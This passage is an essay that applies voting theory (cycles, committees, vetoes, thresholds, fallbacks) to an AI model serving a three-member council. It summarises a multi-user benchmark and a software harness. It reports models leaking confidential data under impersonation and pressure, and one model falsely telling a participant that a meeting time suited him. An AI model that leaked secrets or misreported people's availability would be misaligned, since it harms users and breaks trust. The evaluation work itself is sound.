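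### When subjects overlap

A spending limit can violate the second assumption. The budget (5, 6) costs $110,000. If the town has only $90,000, a council that votes on roads first will choose 5 and have 4 left for the library, while a council that votes on the library first will choose 6 and have 3 left for roads. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose between (5, 4) and (3, 6), at least if members don't look ahead.

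*Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) compares two ways of voting by subject. In one, voters settle the subjects in a fixed order, as in this example. In the other, there is no order, and a budget is an equilibrium if each amount is the majority's choice given the other amount. With the $90,000 limit, every way of dividing the money from (5, 4) to (3, 6) is an equilibrium. Voting by subject still prevents a cycle, but it no longer determines a single budget.

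Members may also disagree about which subject a question belongs to. A parking lot for the library could count as either roads or library spending. If Ana were in charge of the library and Ben of roads, both would have a reason to claim the decision. An assistant that sorted requests by subject would settle such disputes itself.

The choice of subjects can change the budget even when nobody disputes a boundary. Suppose the council votes first on total spending, then on how much more the library should get than roads. The members' ideal totals are 10, 14 and 6, so the median is 10. Their ideal differences are 6, −2 and −4, so the median is −2, and the library gets 2 less than roads. The stable budget now gives 6 to roads and 4 to the library, instead of 5 and 6, although no member has changed their mind. Whoever defines the subjects has a form of agenda power, and may exercise it long before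 anyone proposes a budget.

### Trading votes across subjects

Ana and Chloe could reach (4, 5.5) by trading votes. Chloe would support Ana's cut to roads, and Ana would then support Chloe's cut to the library. But once the roads cut has passed, the outcome is 2.83 from Ana's ideal, and keeping her promise would increase that distance to 3.20, so Chloe has good reason to doubt that Ana will keep it. Putting both cuts in a single motion would avoid this problem, but the rule of one subject per proposal forbids that.

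Preventing trades can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of the council's three members wants $90,000 for a project in their own district and nothing for the other two projects. In separate votes, the council funds none of them, because funding any project, even partly, helps one member and hurts the other two. Yet all three members would prefer to spend $30,000 on each project, which would put each of them about $73,500 from their ideal in straight-line distance instead of $90,000.

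Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, argue that legislatures use committees to get the benefits of trading votes without relying on promises. In their main example, one group of legislators wants dams and bridges, and another wants a regulatory agency that will serve its constituents for years. They trade votes, and both get what they want. But once the dams are built, the first group can join the legislators left out of the deal and abolish the agency's benefits. The second group can foresee this and may refuse the trade.

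Promises about future votes have other weaknesses. The bill may change before the vote. A legislator may also claim that voters back home have turned against it, which colleagues can't easily check. Weingast and Marshall accept that repeated dealings give people a reason to keep their word, but they think this isn't enough when legislators have private information and nobody can plan for every event. About 10% of the members of Congress also changed each term, and new members may not honor their predecessors' bargains.

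Their model of a committee system has three main features:

- Only the committee responsible for a subject may bring a change in that subject to a vote, and a majority of the whole legislature must still prefer the change to the status quo.
- Members keep their committee seats for as long as they want them and win reelection. The longest-serving members lead the committees, and nobody can sell a seat.
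- Members bid for vacant seats. They give up the chance of a seat elsewhere to do so, and therefore tend to seek the committees that are most important to their constituents.

In the example, the second group would sit on the committee that handles regulation. Even if a majority wanted to take away the agency's benefits, the committee would not bring the proposal to a vote. The legislators have traded influence over whole subjects, so they no longer need to remember who owes whom a vote.

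But a committee that can block every proposal on its subject can also keep spending away from the median. Suppose the council has adopted (5, 6) and only Ana may propose changes to library spending. An election then replaces Ben with someone who wants to spend 2 on the library. Chloe and the new member would both like to cut the amount to 2, but Ana won't propose it. In Weingast and Marshall's model, legislators who want to change a policy may first have to win a majority on its committee, so small political changes have little effect.

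The boundaries between committees also affect which bargains succeed. Members of the same committee can put both sides of a deal into one bill, which makes the deal harder to break. Weingast and Marshall cite the Agriculture Committee, where urban members wanted food stamps and rural members wanted farm benefits. The council could likewise combine roads and the library into one subject, so that Ana and Chloe could pass their two cuts together. But it would lose the stability that came from keeping the subjects apart.

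The theory also assumes that parties don't constrain how legislators vote. That may suit a council of three independents, but it's less convincing for a legislature whose party leaders can enforce a deal themselves.

### What AI developers provide

An AI assistant could divide authority similarly, taking instructions about the library only from Ana and about roads only from Ben. Developers already have rules about whose instructions an assistant should follow.

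*Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists three main kinds of principal for Anthropic's AI model, Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Anthropic has the highest authority, and operators generally have more than users. When a conversation has several users, the operator can tell Claude how to rank them or what authority each one has. For example, one user might be in charge of a project's design and another of its resources. Anthropic compares this to how complex human organizations work.

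OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list its levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. Instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, outrank those from users. All users share one level. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier. This rule makes sense when one person changes their mind, but on the council it would give the decision to whichever member wrote last.

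OpenAI's rules for assistants that take actions raise a similar problem. The assistant must stay within a scope agreed with the user, as a consultant does under a contract. With three users, the rule doesn't settle whether Ben's agreement is enough. The assistant also shouldn't decide for itself what is best for the town. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

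Both companies let the business that sets up a product decide how much authority its users have. For the council, the product might be set up by a software supplier or the town clerk. If the clerk sets it up, the assistant would give the clerk's settings more authority than messages from the elected members, although the clerk works for them. The council could correct this by adopting the text of the settings as a resolution and requiring another vote to change it.

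### Testing assistants with several users

Yang and colleagues designed their simulated office work, a benchmark called Muses-Bench, to test how well models follow such settings. They describe the assistant's task with a formula:

maximize w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), where a ∈ F(C, Π)

Uᵢ(a) measures how well action *a* serves user *i*, given that user's authority and private information. The weight wᵢ is the user's priority. F(C, Π) is the set of actions that the policy Π permits, given the shared information C. For example, the policy can forbid the assistant from satisfying a junior user's request at the expense of a senior user's conflicting request. The formula is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's with hard limits added, and someone other than the model must supply both the weights and the limits.

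The benchmark covers three special cases of the formula:

- **Instructions.** Between two and ten users make requests, and higher authority wins any conflict. In 304 scenarios, the model lists which requests it accepts and refuses. In another 1,298, it carries out requests that software can check, such as writing a report of at most 100 words.
- **Access control.** The model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people allowed to see it. Other users try to get the information by claiming false authorization, applying pressure or playing a role. There are 216 scenarios.
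- **Meetings.** The model has to find a time that suits every required participant. In half of the 216 scenarios, participants give their availability at the start. In the rest, the model has to ask for some of it.

The score for choosing requests is twice the number of requests the model correctly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. Accepting a bad request and refusing a good one both lower the score. The table gives results for five of the 26 models, as percentages.

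| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping information private | Serving authorized users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

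Newer models did much better overall. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 56.6 across the five scores, compared with 87.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. But conflict between users still lowered nearly every model's accuracy in carrying out requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. GLM-5.3 lost only three points.

Some models also got worse at protecting information as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97% to 82% by the fifth round and then leveled off. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku first refused an unauthorized request, then revealed a secret session ID while still insisting that direct access was prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it often failed to give authorized users what they asked for, which the privacy score doesn't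 measure.

Having several users doesn't always make leaks worse. Yang and colleagues reran the access-control scenarios on four models with the attacker as the only user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 in a group. GPT-5.2, however, leaked nothing in a group but leaked in about a third of the conversations when alone with the attacker.

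Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3 failed to find a valid time in a fifth of cases, and success rates fell as groups grew. In one conversation, a participant named Rupert said he couldn't meet at 10:30 on Wednesday because of system maintenance, but Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on that time and told Rupert that it suited him. When Yang and colleagues had a single organizer answer from everyone's calendars, the success rates of four models rose by 15 to 32 points. This suggests that keeping track of separate people was harder than finding a suitable time. The success rates also depended on which model played the participants, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how an assistant would do in a real office.

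A council might worry that an assistant would defer to a member with an impressive title. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the highest authority to the user with the most junior job title and explaining that authority depended on responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

Every scenario has a fixed rule about whose request counts, and the scores measure only whether models obey it. A model with perfect scores would therefore be good at following a chain of command, but the test wouldn't show how it treats equals who disagree. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining users' preferences to future work, and they don't recommend that organizations adopt the benchmark's hierarchy. They would base authority on an open policy that users can check, and let users contest the assistant's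 decisions.

### Enforcing authority outside the model

Explaining the rules more carefully doesn't always make a model more accurate. When Yang and colleagues added a register of each user's identity and authority to the prompt, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B but fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deleting every lower-ranked user's request before it reached the model raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but didn't help Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the deleted requests contained useful context.

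Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, move part of the job to ordinary software around the model. Their system has four modules:

1. The Gatekeeper records each user's authority and the protected information they may see. It takes this from the organization's stated policy before any model runs, so nothing a user writes can change it.
2. The Mediator uses a language model to plan how to treat each user. It may follow a request in full, follow the parts that don't conflict with a higher-ranked user's, or put it off. It can also refuse access while offering other help.
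3. The Workers are separate calls to a language model, one for each user. Each Worker sees only that user's messages and the Mediator's guidance, which stops one user from slipping instructions into another's conversation.
4. The ComplianceChecker is ordinary code that inspects every reply. If a reply to an unauthorized user contains protected text, the code replaces it with a standard refusal. If a reply breaks a checkable instruction, the code sends it back for revision.

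Fan and colleagues compared this system with the usual single-model setup on the benchmark's instruction and access-control tasks. They didn't test meetings.

| Model | Authorized requests served, before and after | Accuracy when instructions conflict, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% → 99% | 87% → 97% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 72% → 99% | 85% → 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 99% | 58% → 92% |
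| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% → 59% | 31% → 78% |

All four models also had perfect privacy scores under Harness-MU, but the score counts a leak only when a reply contains protected text word for word, and the ComplianceChecker removes exactly those replies. A model could still reveal a salary by paraphrasing it or giving a hint, without lowering its score. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that text matching can miss disguised leaks and suggest methods that track where information goes.

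The other gains are better evidence for the design. The ComplianceChecker tests instructions in the same way as the benchmark, so a model can correct its mistakes before scoring. But when instructions conflicted, these corrections added only 3 to 6.5 points, so most of GPT-4.1 nano's 47-point improvement came from the earlier modules.

The system needs far more computation than the single model. In the access-control tests with DeepSeek, it used about 152,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per scenario, compared with the single model's 30,000. It was still 11% faster because the Workers ran at the same time.

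When the rules are in software, a user who convinces a Worker that they are the finance director still has the same entry in the Gatekeeper's records. To gain access, they would have to change the records or find a leak that the checker can't recognize. The records also give the council something definite to inspect. But software enforces a mistaken entry as reliably as a correct one, and it can only check rules that are written precisely. "No payment without a recorded resolution" would be fairly easy to check, while "nothing that harms the library" would not. Fan and colleagues also tested only written replies, leaving actions such as changing a database to later work.

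### Three equal directors

A ranking can settle a conflict between a manager and an intern, but not one between three directors of equal rank. Harness-MU shows what can happen when software ranks the directors anyway.

Fan and colleagues require the system to satisfy all the core goals of the users with the highest authority. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all have that authority and their goals are the library (L), roads (R) and the tax cut (T), no budget can satisfy this requirement. The Mediator's instructions worsen the problem by requiring it to follow every top-ranked user. Each Worker sees only one member's requests, so Ana could receive a draft library budget, Ben a draft roads budget and Chloe a draft tax cut. Each might reasonably think the assistant was carrying out their plan.

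With equal weights, Yang and colleagues' formula would again favor the mixed package (M), but a majority would still replace it. Giving Ana a higher rank would make her a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Dividing subjects among the directors helps with routine matters. Ana could approve the library's opening hours and Ben could schedule road repairs without consulting anyone else. Neither can decide alone how to divide the town's spare money, because money spent on one subject is unavailable for the others. For that decision, the assistant needs a rule for how many directors must agree before it acts.

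## Vetoes, larger majorities and the fallback when nothing passes

The council's votes can cycle because two of its three members can adopt a budget. If a budget needed all three votes, Ben would block the library (L), Chloe would block roads (R) and Ana would block the tax cut (T). Only the mixed package (M) could replace last year's budget (S), and only if someone proposed it. M would then stay in place, because every alternative is worse for at least one member.

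A higher threshold shrinks every budget's win set, since fewer alternatives can attract enough votes. It also enlarges the core, the set of unbeaten options. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that when the core is empty, some group always has both the votes and the desire to change the outcome, whereas when the core is large, an outcome can survive long after members' opinions have moved away from it. Requiring unanimity on the council would make L, R and T stable as well as M, so the council would keep whichever of the four it already had.

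### How many votes prevent a cycle

Suppose *k* options form a cycle, and at least *d* of the *n* voters support each step from one option to the next. Each step then has at most *n* − *d* voters who don't support it. Every voter with a consistent ranking fails to support at least one step, because nobody can prefer each option to the one before it all the way around. A cycle is therefore possible only if *k*(*n* − *d*) is at least *n*. The council's cycle just meets this condition, with three steps and one opponent for each.

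Greenberg (1979) proved in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* that, with *n* voters, a list of *k* options is guaranteed to contain an unbeaten one if and only if the number of votes required exceeds *n*(*k* − 1)/*k*. With five budgets and three members, that is more than 2.4 votes, so the council needs a unanimity rule to guarantee an unbeaten budget.

Greenberg's better-known condition applies when the options are points in a space with *m* dimensions:

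d > nm / (m + 1)

The space must be bounded and have no gaps, and each member's preferences must be continuous and convex, as they are when members judge budgets by distance from an ideal. The table gives the smallest number of votes that guarantees a stable point.

| Members | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
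| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 435 | 218 | 291 | 327 | 363 |

A council of three that decides on two amounts, one for roads and one for the library, again needs unanimity. Adding a fourth member would change this, because an ordinary majority of four is three votes, which is enough when there are two amounts to decide. But a council of four could split two against two, which would leave the fallback in place.

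These thresholds guarantee a stable point even under the worst possible arrangement of opinions, but a lower threshold is often enough in larger bodies. Miller gives two examples of legislatures with 435 members, one with opinions spread fairly evenly and the other with two opposing blocs of almost equal size. In both, a stable point exists once a change needs 230 votes, only 12 more than a simple majority. A council of three cannot raise its threshold slightly, because the next step above two votes is unanimity. If its members' ideal points form a triangle, however small, no budget is stable under the two-vote rule.

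Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that if change requires a majority of about 64%, no alternative can defeat the average of people's ideal points in a large population, whatever the number of dimensions. In the simplest case, the result assumes that people judge outcomes by distance from their ideal points, and that the distribution of those points has a single peak and thins out steadily in every direction, as a bell curve does (formally, the logarithm of the density is concave). Any straight line through the average then has at least 37% of the population on each side, so a move away from it can win at most about 63% of the votes.

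This result suits an assistant that serves a broad public better than one that serves a council. The preferences of three people don't form a smooth distribution, and 64% of three members rounds up to two votes, the same majority that already produces a cycle. The guarantee can also fail for a large population divided into separate camps.

### Vetoes and second chambers

A body can make change harder by requiring the consent of particular people, without raising the number of votes needed. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses the term "veto player" for any person or group whose agreement a change requires. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. On the council, the effect depends on who must agree.

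| Who must agree | Budgets that can replace S | Stable budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Any two members | L, R, T, M | none |
| Any two, including Ana | L, R, M | L |
| Ana and Ben | R, M | L, R |
| All three | M | L, R, T, M |

A veto for Ana breaks the cycle in her favor. Others may propose roads or the mixed package, but she and Chloe can then replace either with the library. If Ana and Ben govern as a fixed coalition, Chloe's vote stops mattering. Tsebelis likewise compares a parliament in which any majority can form with one governed by a stable coalition. Policy is harder to change in the second because each coalition partner has a veto.

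Tsebelis gives the European Union as an example of reducing vetoes. Until the Single European Act of 1987, member governments normally decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers. The Act brought in qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. The EU then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed its single market within five years.

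Adding a veto player doesn't always change what can pass. If Ana wants to spend 2 on roads and Ben wants to spend 8, and both already have a veto, giving a veto to someone who wants 5 has no effect, because that person also prefers any change that Ana and Ben both prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to stability unless one also knows how far apart the veto holders' preferences are.

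A second chamber works in a similar way. In Miller's one-dimensional case, a single chamber would settle on its median. If the median member of one chamber wants to spend 4 and the median member of the other wants 7, every amount from 4 to 7 is stable. Hammond and Miller (1987) show in *The Core of the Constitution* that two chambers and an executive veto both tend to make outcomes stable. A legislature's power to override the veto works against this, but they conclude that stable outcomes remain likely.

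The form of the veto matters too. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, compares a simple veto, which rejects a whole bill, with an item veto, which strikes out parts of it. Suppose a town spends 2 on roads, the council's median member wants 8 and the mayor wants 4. If the council passes 8, the mayor vetoes it, because 2 is closer to the mayor's preferred 4. The town keeps spending 2, though the mayor and the council would both have preferred 5. A council that thought ahead would pass slightly less than 6, which the mayor would accept. With an item veto, the mayor could cut 8 down to 4. So an assistant that lets a finance officer edit a resolution before payment gives that officer much more power than one that offers only "approve" and "reject".

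### Language models under majority rule and unanimity

A unanimity rule helps a group only if somebody proposes a plan that everyone can accept. The rule gives the proposer a reason to make a better offer, because the plan needs every vote. Earlier theorists concluded that unanimity is uniquely bad for voters because it wastes the information they hold, but Bond and Eraslan (2007) show in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* that this conclusion assumes the proposal is the same under every voting rule.

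The language models in Ali's experiments often failed to make that better offer. In each game, one model played three representatives through separate calls, with each representative instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received its fallback payoff.

In the first study, GPT-4.1 played 18 games under majority rule and under unanimity, with eight plans in each game. The representatives' interests conflicted in 12 of the games. In those 12, exactly one plan was better than the fallback for everyone. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two replied with counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Ali ran this last stage twice under each rule, once with the representatives' messages visible and once with only their chosen plans visible, which gave 24 final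 offers per rule in the conflict games.

Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of the 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped all three groups. In the six games without a conflict, the best plan passed every time under both rules.

Unanimity protected the potential losers, but groups that required it missed most of the available compromises. The proposer put the compromise to a final vote in only two of the 24 cases, and the other two representatives never suggested it in their counteroffers.

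Ali then tested whether simple arithmetic would help. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played 60 games under unanimity with four plans in each. These are the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer | Representative making a request | Third representative | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| P2 | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

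The representative who stood to lose from P2 could ask for a plan before the proposer chose one. In this game, that representative asked for P1, but the proposer offered P2 and the vote failed. Everyone received the fallback, although all three would have done better under P1 or P4.

In each of the 60 games, Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three votes, but showed only one copy how many groups would gain under each plan. With that copy, 31 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that helped everyone, compared with 6 for the other copy.

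The voting worked well. Across both conditions, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative who would have lost points voted against the other 83. That representative had asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, so the obstacle was what the proposer chose to offer.

The improvement is large but starts from a low base. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have picked one of them half the time, and with the numbers, the model did so about as often. Putting the requested plan straight to a vote would have produced a suitable ballot in every game, though Ali didn't run votes under such a rule.

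These games were also simpler than real councils. The payoffs were known, the menus were short, each game allowed one final offer, and the same model played every role. Ali tested the effect of the numbers on votes with only one model, and only under unanimity. The final design also followed several earlier studies, and Ali did not statistically correct for the full set of comparisons in the series.

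On the council, the assistant could show that M is better than S for three members, while L, R and T are each better than S for two. This would point a proposer who needs unanimity toward M. Under majority rule, the same information could help Ana see that L has enough votes, so showing it wouldn't necessarily lead to a compromise.

### Who gains when nothing passes

Blocking a proposal keeps the fallback in place, so a higher voting threshold gives power to whoever prefers the fallback. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) studies a committee that votes repeatedly on two options when delay makes its members worse off. If the committee needs more than a simple majority, the power to choose the outcome moves from the median voter to a more extreme one.

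The council's fallback treats its members equally, because each of them values S at 4. Under unanimity, other fallbacks would have very different effects.

| Fallback | Budgets that all three members prefer to it |
|---|---|
| S, last year's budget | M |
| T, which returns spare money to residents | none |
| M, the mixed package | none |
| No budget at all, which every member values at −5 | L, R, T, M, S |

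If the law returned unspent money to residents, Chloe could get the tax cut just by voting no. If the town had to close its offices without a budget, the first person to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could get almost any budget passed. If M were the fallback, the council would get M without anyone proposing it. But choosing M as the fallback amounts to choosing the budget, and any two members could object that they prefer something else.

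A body can also deadlock under simple majority rule. On 27 March 2019, the UK House of Commons voted on eight options for leaving the European Union. Members of parliament (MPs) voted on a paper ballot and could support as many options as they liked, according to The Spectator. The results below come from UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* and, for the second round the following week, its *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes*.

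| Option | First round, for and against | Second round, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Public vote to confirm any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | – |
| Common Market 2.0, a close economic relationship | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Cancel Brexit to avoid leaving without a deal | 184–293 | – |
| Leave without a deal | 160–400 | – |
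| Contingent preferential trade arrangements | 139–422 | – |
| Membership of two European trade groupings, EFTA and the EEA | 65–377 | – |

The second round included a fourth motion, on parliamentary supremacy, which lost 191 to 292. Supporters had adjusted two of the options to attract more MPs (Thimont-Jack, *Parliament once again rejected all Brexit options*), but even the closest motion lost by three votes.

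The votes were not legally binding, and the cabinet abstained in the first round, according to the BBC's *Speaker announces results of eight Brexit indicative votes*. They still show how a body can reject its fallback without removing it. Although 400 MPs had just voted against leaving without a deal on 12 April, Britain would do so unless Parliament approved a deal or the EU allowed more time. The government later asked for more time and got it.

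The failure of all eight options doesn't prove that MPs' preferences formed a cycle, because the MPs never compared the options with one another. An MP could also vote against a tolerable option in the hope that a better one would pass. The council could get the same result. If each member approves only their favorite budget, L, R and T get one vote each and M gets none, so all four fail. If each member instead approves every budget they prefer to S, all four pass. An assistant that runs such a ballot should therefore name the fallback in each question, for example "L or last year's budget?", and say in advance what happens if several options pass.

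### Vetoes that protect extreme decisions

A veto makes a law harder to pass, but it also makes an existing law harder to repeal. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, argues that the common defense of vetoes, that they make policy both stable and moderate, overlooks this second effect. A party that briefly has full control may pass a more extreme law when power is usually divided, because its opponents are less likely to be able to repeal it.

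Stephenson's numerical example has two periods, with an election before each. A party wants a law that is worth 4 to it and means a loss of 2 for its opponents. Passing the law takes effort worth 2, and repealing it takes effort worth 0.5. The party can instead pass a moderate version by giving up 1.5 to its opponents. That reduces their loss to 0.5, which is too small to make repeal worthwhile.

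With a single chamber, each party has a 50% chance of winning control at each election. The extreme law then has a 50% chance of surviving, so its expected value to the party is 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0. The moderate law is worth 4 − 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the party chooses it.

Now suppose there are two chambers, and each party has an independent 50% chance of winning each. The opponents can repeal the extreme law only if they win both, so it has a 75% chance of surviving. Its expected value rises to 0.75 × 4 − 2 = 1, and a party with full control now chooses it. Full control is rarer, but the opponents' expected loss still rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

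The effect depends on how far power is divided. If every faction always has a veto, only laws that all of them accept can pass, so policy is stable and moderate. Extreme laws are most likely at intermediate levels of division, where a party sometimes gets full control and repeal is difficult. Stephenson assumes that a law doesn't affect the next election and that its long-term effects matter most. The evidence from real legislatures is mixed, and Stephenson claims only to have identified a possibility that researchers should test.

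The model doesn't cover decisions that need regular renewal, such as the council's annual budget. It applies better to a standing order, such as one that lets the assistant sign contracts until the council withdraws permission. If two members can give that order but all three must agree to cancel it, a temporary majority of two has a strong incentive to make the order as broad as possible.

### Groups that choose their own rule

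*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, treats the choice of voting threshold as a tradeoff. A higher threshold makes members less likely to be hurt by a decision, but reaching one takes more time and effort. The best rule minimizes the combined harm, time and effort, and for a trivial matter it may let one person decide.

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) had 17 groups of five people play nine rounds each. At the start of each round, the group chose how many votes a decision would need, from one to five. A randomly chosen member then proposed a point on a grid. Each person started with $30 and lost between 10 and 50 cents for every unit between the group's point and their own ideal. The group also paid between 50 cents and $2 for each vote the proposer collected. If three proposals failed or two minutes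 passed, everyone earned nothing for that round.

People wanted higher thresholds when votes were cheap and a bad decision would cost them more. The average threshold they voted for was 3.66 when votes were cheapest and bad decisions cost the most, and 2.18 when votes were most expensive and bad decisions cost the least. No group adopted unanimity. In seven of the 153 rounds, a group failed to reach its own threshold and earned nothing.

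Groups with lower thresholds also earned more on average, but this doesn't show that vetoes are bad in general. The experiment charged directly for votes and gave everyone nothing if no proposal passed, so its design made holding out expensive. The groups might have chosen differently with a fallback as tolerable as S. The results support Buchanan and Tullock's main idea more strongly, because people adjusted the rule as the costs changed. A council could likewise let one member approve a $50 repair but require all three to agree before the assistant sells a building.

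### Thresholds and a fallback for an assistant

An assistant's actions often last for months, so the council needs separate rules for starting, continuing and stopping them. One possible set of rules is this:

| Step | Votes needed | If the members can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Start something hard to reverse | 3 | The fallback stays in place |
| Pause it | 1 | It resumes after the next meeting |
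| Stop it | 2 | It continues until its end date |
| Renew it at its end date | 2 | The assistant winds it down |

These rules would keep M in place once the council had adopted it. Any two members could stop it, but the town would then return to S, which all three like less than M. The two couldn't adopt L, R or T instead, because each would need the third member's vote.

The pause has to be temporary. If one member could stop an action permanently, every action would in practice need unanimous support for as long as the action continued. Even a temporary pause can do permanent damage if the town misses a deadline, so the council might limit each member to one pause per project. The end date weakens the incentive Stephenson describes, because a temporary majority can't count on its decision lasting.

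The rule for changing the thresholds matters as much as the thresholds. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) models a constitution as a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary business and one for changing the constitution. A constitution is called self-stable if the group wouldn't vote to change it under its own rules. If budgets needed three votes but changing the rules needed only two, Ana and Chloe could lower the budget threshold to two and then pass the library budget.

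The council should also write down what the assistant does when no decision is in force. The assistant could pay existing debts, answer routine letters and keep buildings secure, but not sign new contracts or delete records. This would be safer than telling it to do nothing, which could leave staff unpaid or a half-built roof open to the rain. The fallback should be tolerable to all three members but nobody's favorite outcome, so that nobody gains much by causing a deadlock.

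### Excluding unacceptable options

An assistant could start by asking what the council's members can't accept, rather than what the council wants. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea as "collective consent". Each person says how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. The method then excludes options that are hard to defend and leaves the final choice to a later procedure. The method may exclude every option or none.

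Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. The simplest rule addresses the first reason by requiring a fixed share of people to accept an option. But this rule can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from a strong objection that a whole minority shares.

For the second reason, they adapt a method that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the 1980s. A group can block an option if nobody in the group finds it acceptable and everyone in the group prefers more than a certain share of all the options to it. That share is 1 minus the group's fraction of the voters, so larger groups can block more.

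Suppose each council member accepts every budget that is at least as good for them as S. One member is a third of the council, so a member can block an unacceptable budget if they prefer more than two thirds of the five budgets to it. Ben prefers four of the five to L, so he can block L. Chloe can block R and Ana can block T for the same reason. That leaves M and S, which all three accept. In the final vote, M beats S 3 to 0.

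This gives each member less power than an ordinary veto. Chloe can't block M by claiming it is unacceptable, because she prefers only two of the five budgets to it. No pair can block M either, because no two members share more than one budget that they both prefer to it.

But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds L2, the near-copy that every member ranks just below L. Ben now prefers four of six budgets to L, exactly two thirds, which is no longer enough to block it. He can block L2, and Ana and Chloe can still block T and R, but the later majority vote would then choose the library. The third reason for exclusion would prevent this, because all three members accept M and Ben doesn't accept L. A council that used only the minority protection would need a rule against near-copies.

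Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a minority has more power to block an option when fewer people accept it. In tests on five datasets covering political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions, methods that lacked one of the three protections in theory also failed to provide it in practice.

The approach seems well suited to setting an assistant's standing permissions, where the council doesn't have to pick a single winner. The members could use it to list the actions the assistant may take without asking, such as renewing a library subscription or closing a flooded road. Any action left off the list would still need a vote.

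## Reading the body's recorded decisions

When the council votes, it produces a text, such as a budget resolution or a list of permitted actions. Its assistant could obey that text without guessing at any further wish the members share. Judges face a similar choice when they apply a statute, and legal scholars have long argued about whether a legislature has any intention beyond the words it enacts.

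Suppose the council resolves to spend $90,000 on a new library, with Ana and Chloe in favor and Ben against. The lowest bid is $80,000, and the resolution doesn't cover what to do with the remaining $10,000. The assistant could buy more books, repair a road or return the money to residents. If the members rank these options as they rank whole budgets, Ana and Chloe prefer books to roads, Ana and Ben prefer roads to a refund, and Ben and Chloe prefer a refund to books. The majority preferences again form a cycle, so the assistant can't settle the choice by asking what the majority would want.

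### Shepsle's argument against legislative intent

Shepsle's 1992 article, which called Congress a "they", denied that a law has a single intention behind it. Doerfler traces the reasoning, which goes like this when applied to the library resolution:

1. Several proposals could have beaten last year's budget, but each would have lost to another, so the members' preferences don't single out a winner.
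2. The result therefore depends partly on who decided which proposals came to a vote and which didn't.
3. The vote reveals only that a majority preferred the library to last year's budget. An observer can't separate the will of that majority from the choices of the agenda setter.
4. Members of the majority may also have had different reasons. Ana may want a library, while Chloe may mainly want to keep the money away from roads.

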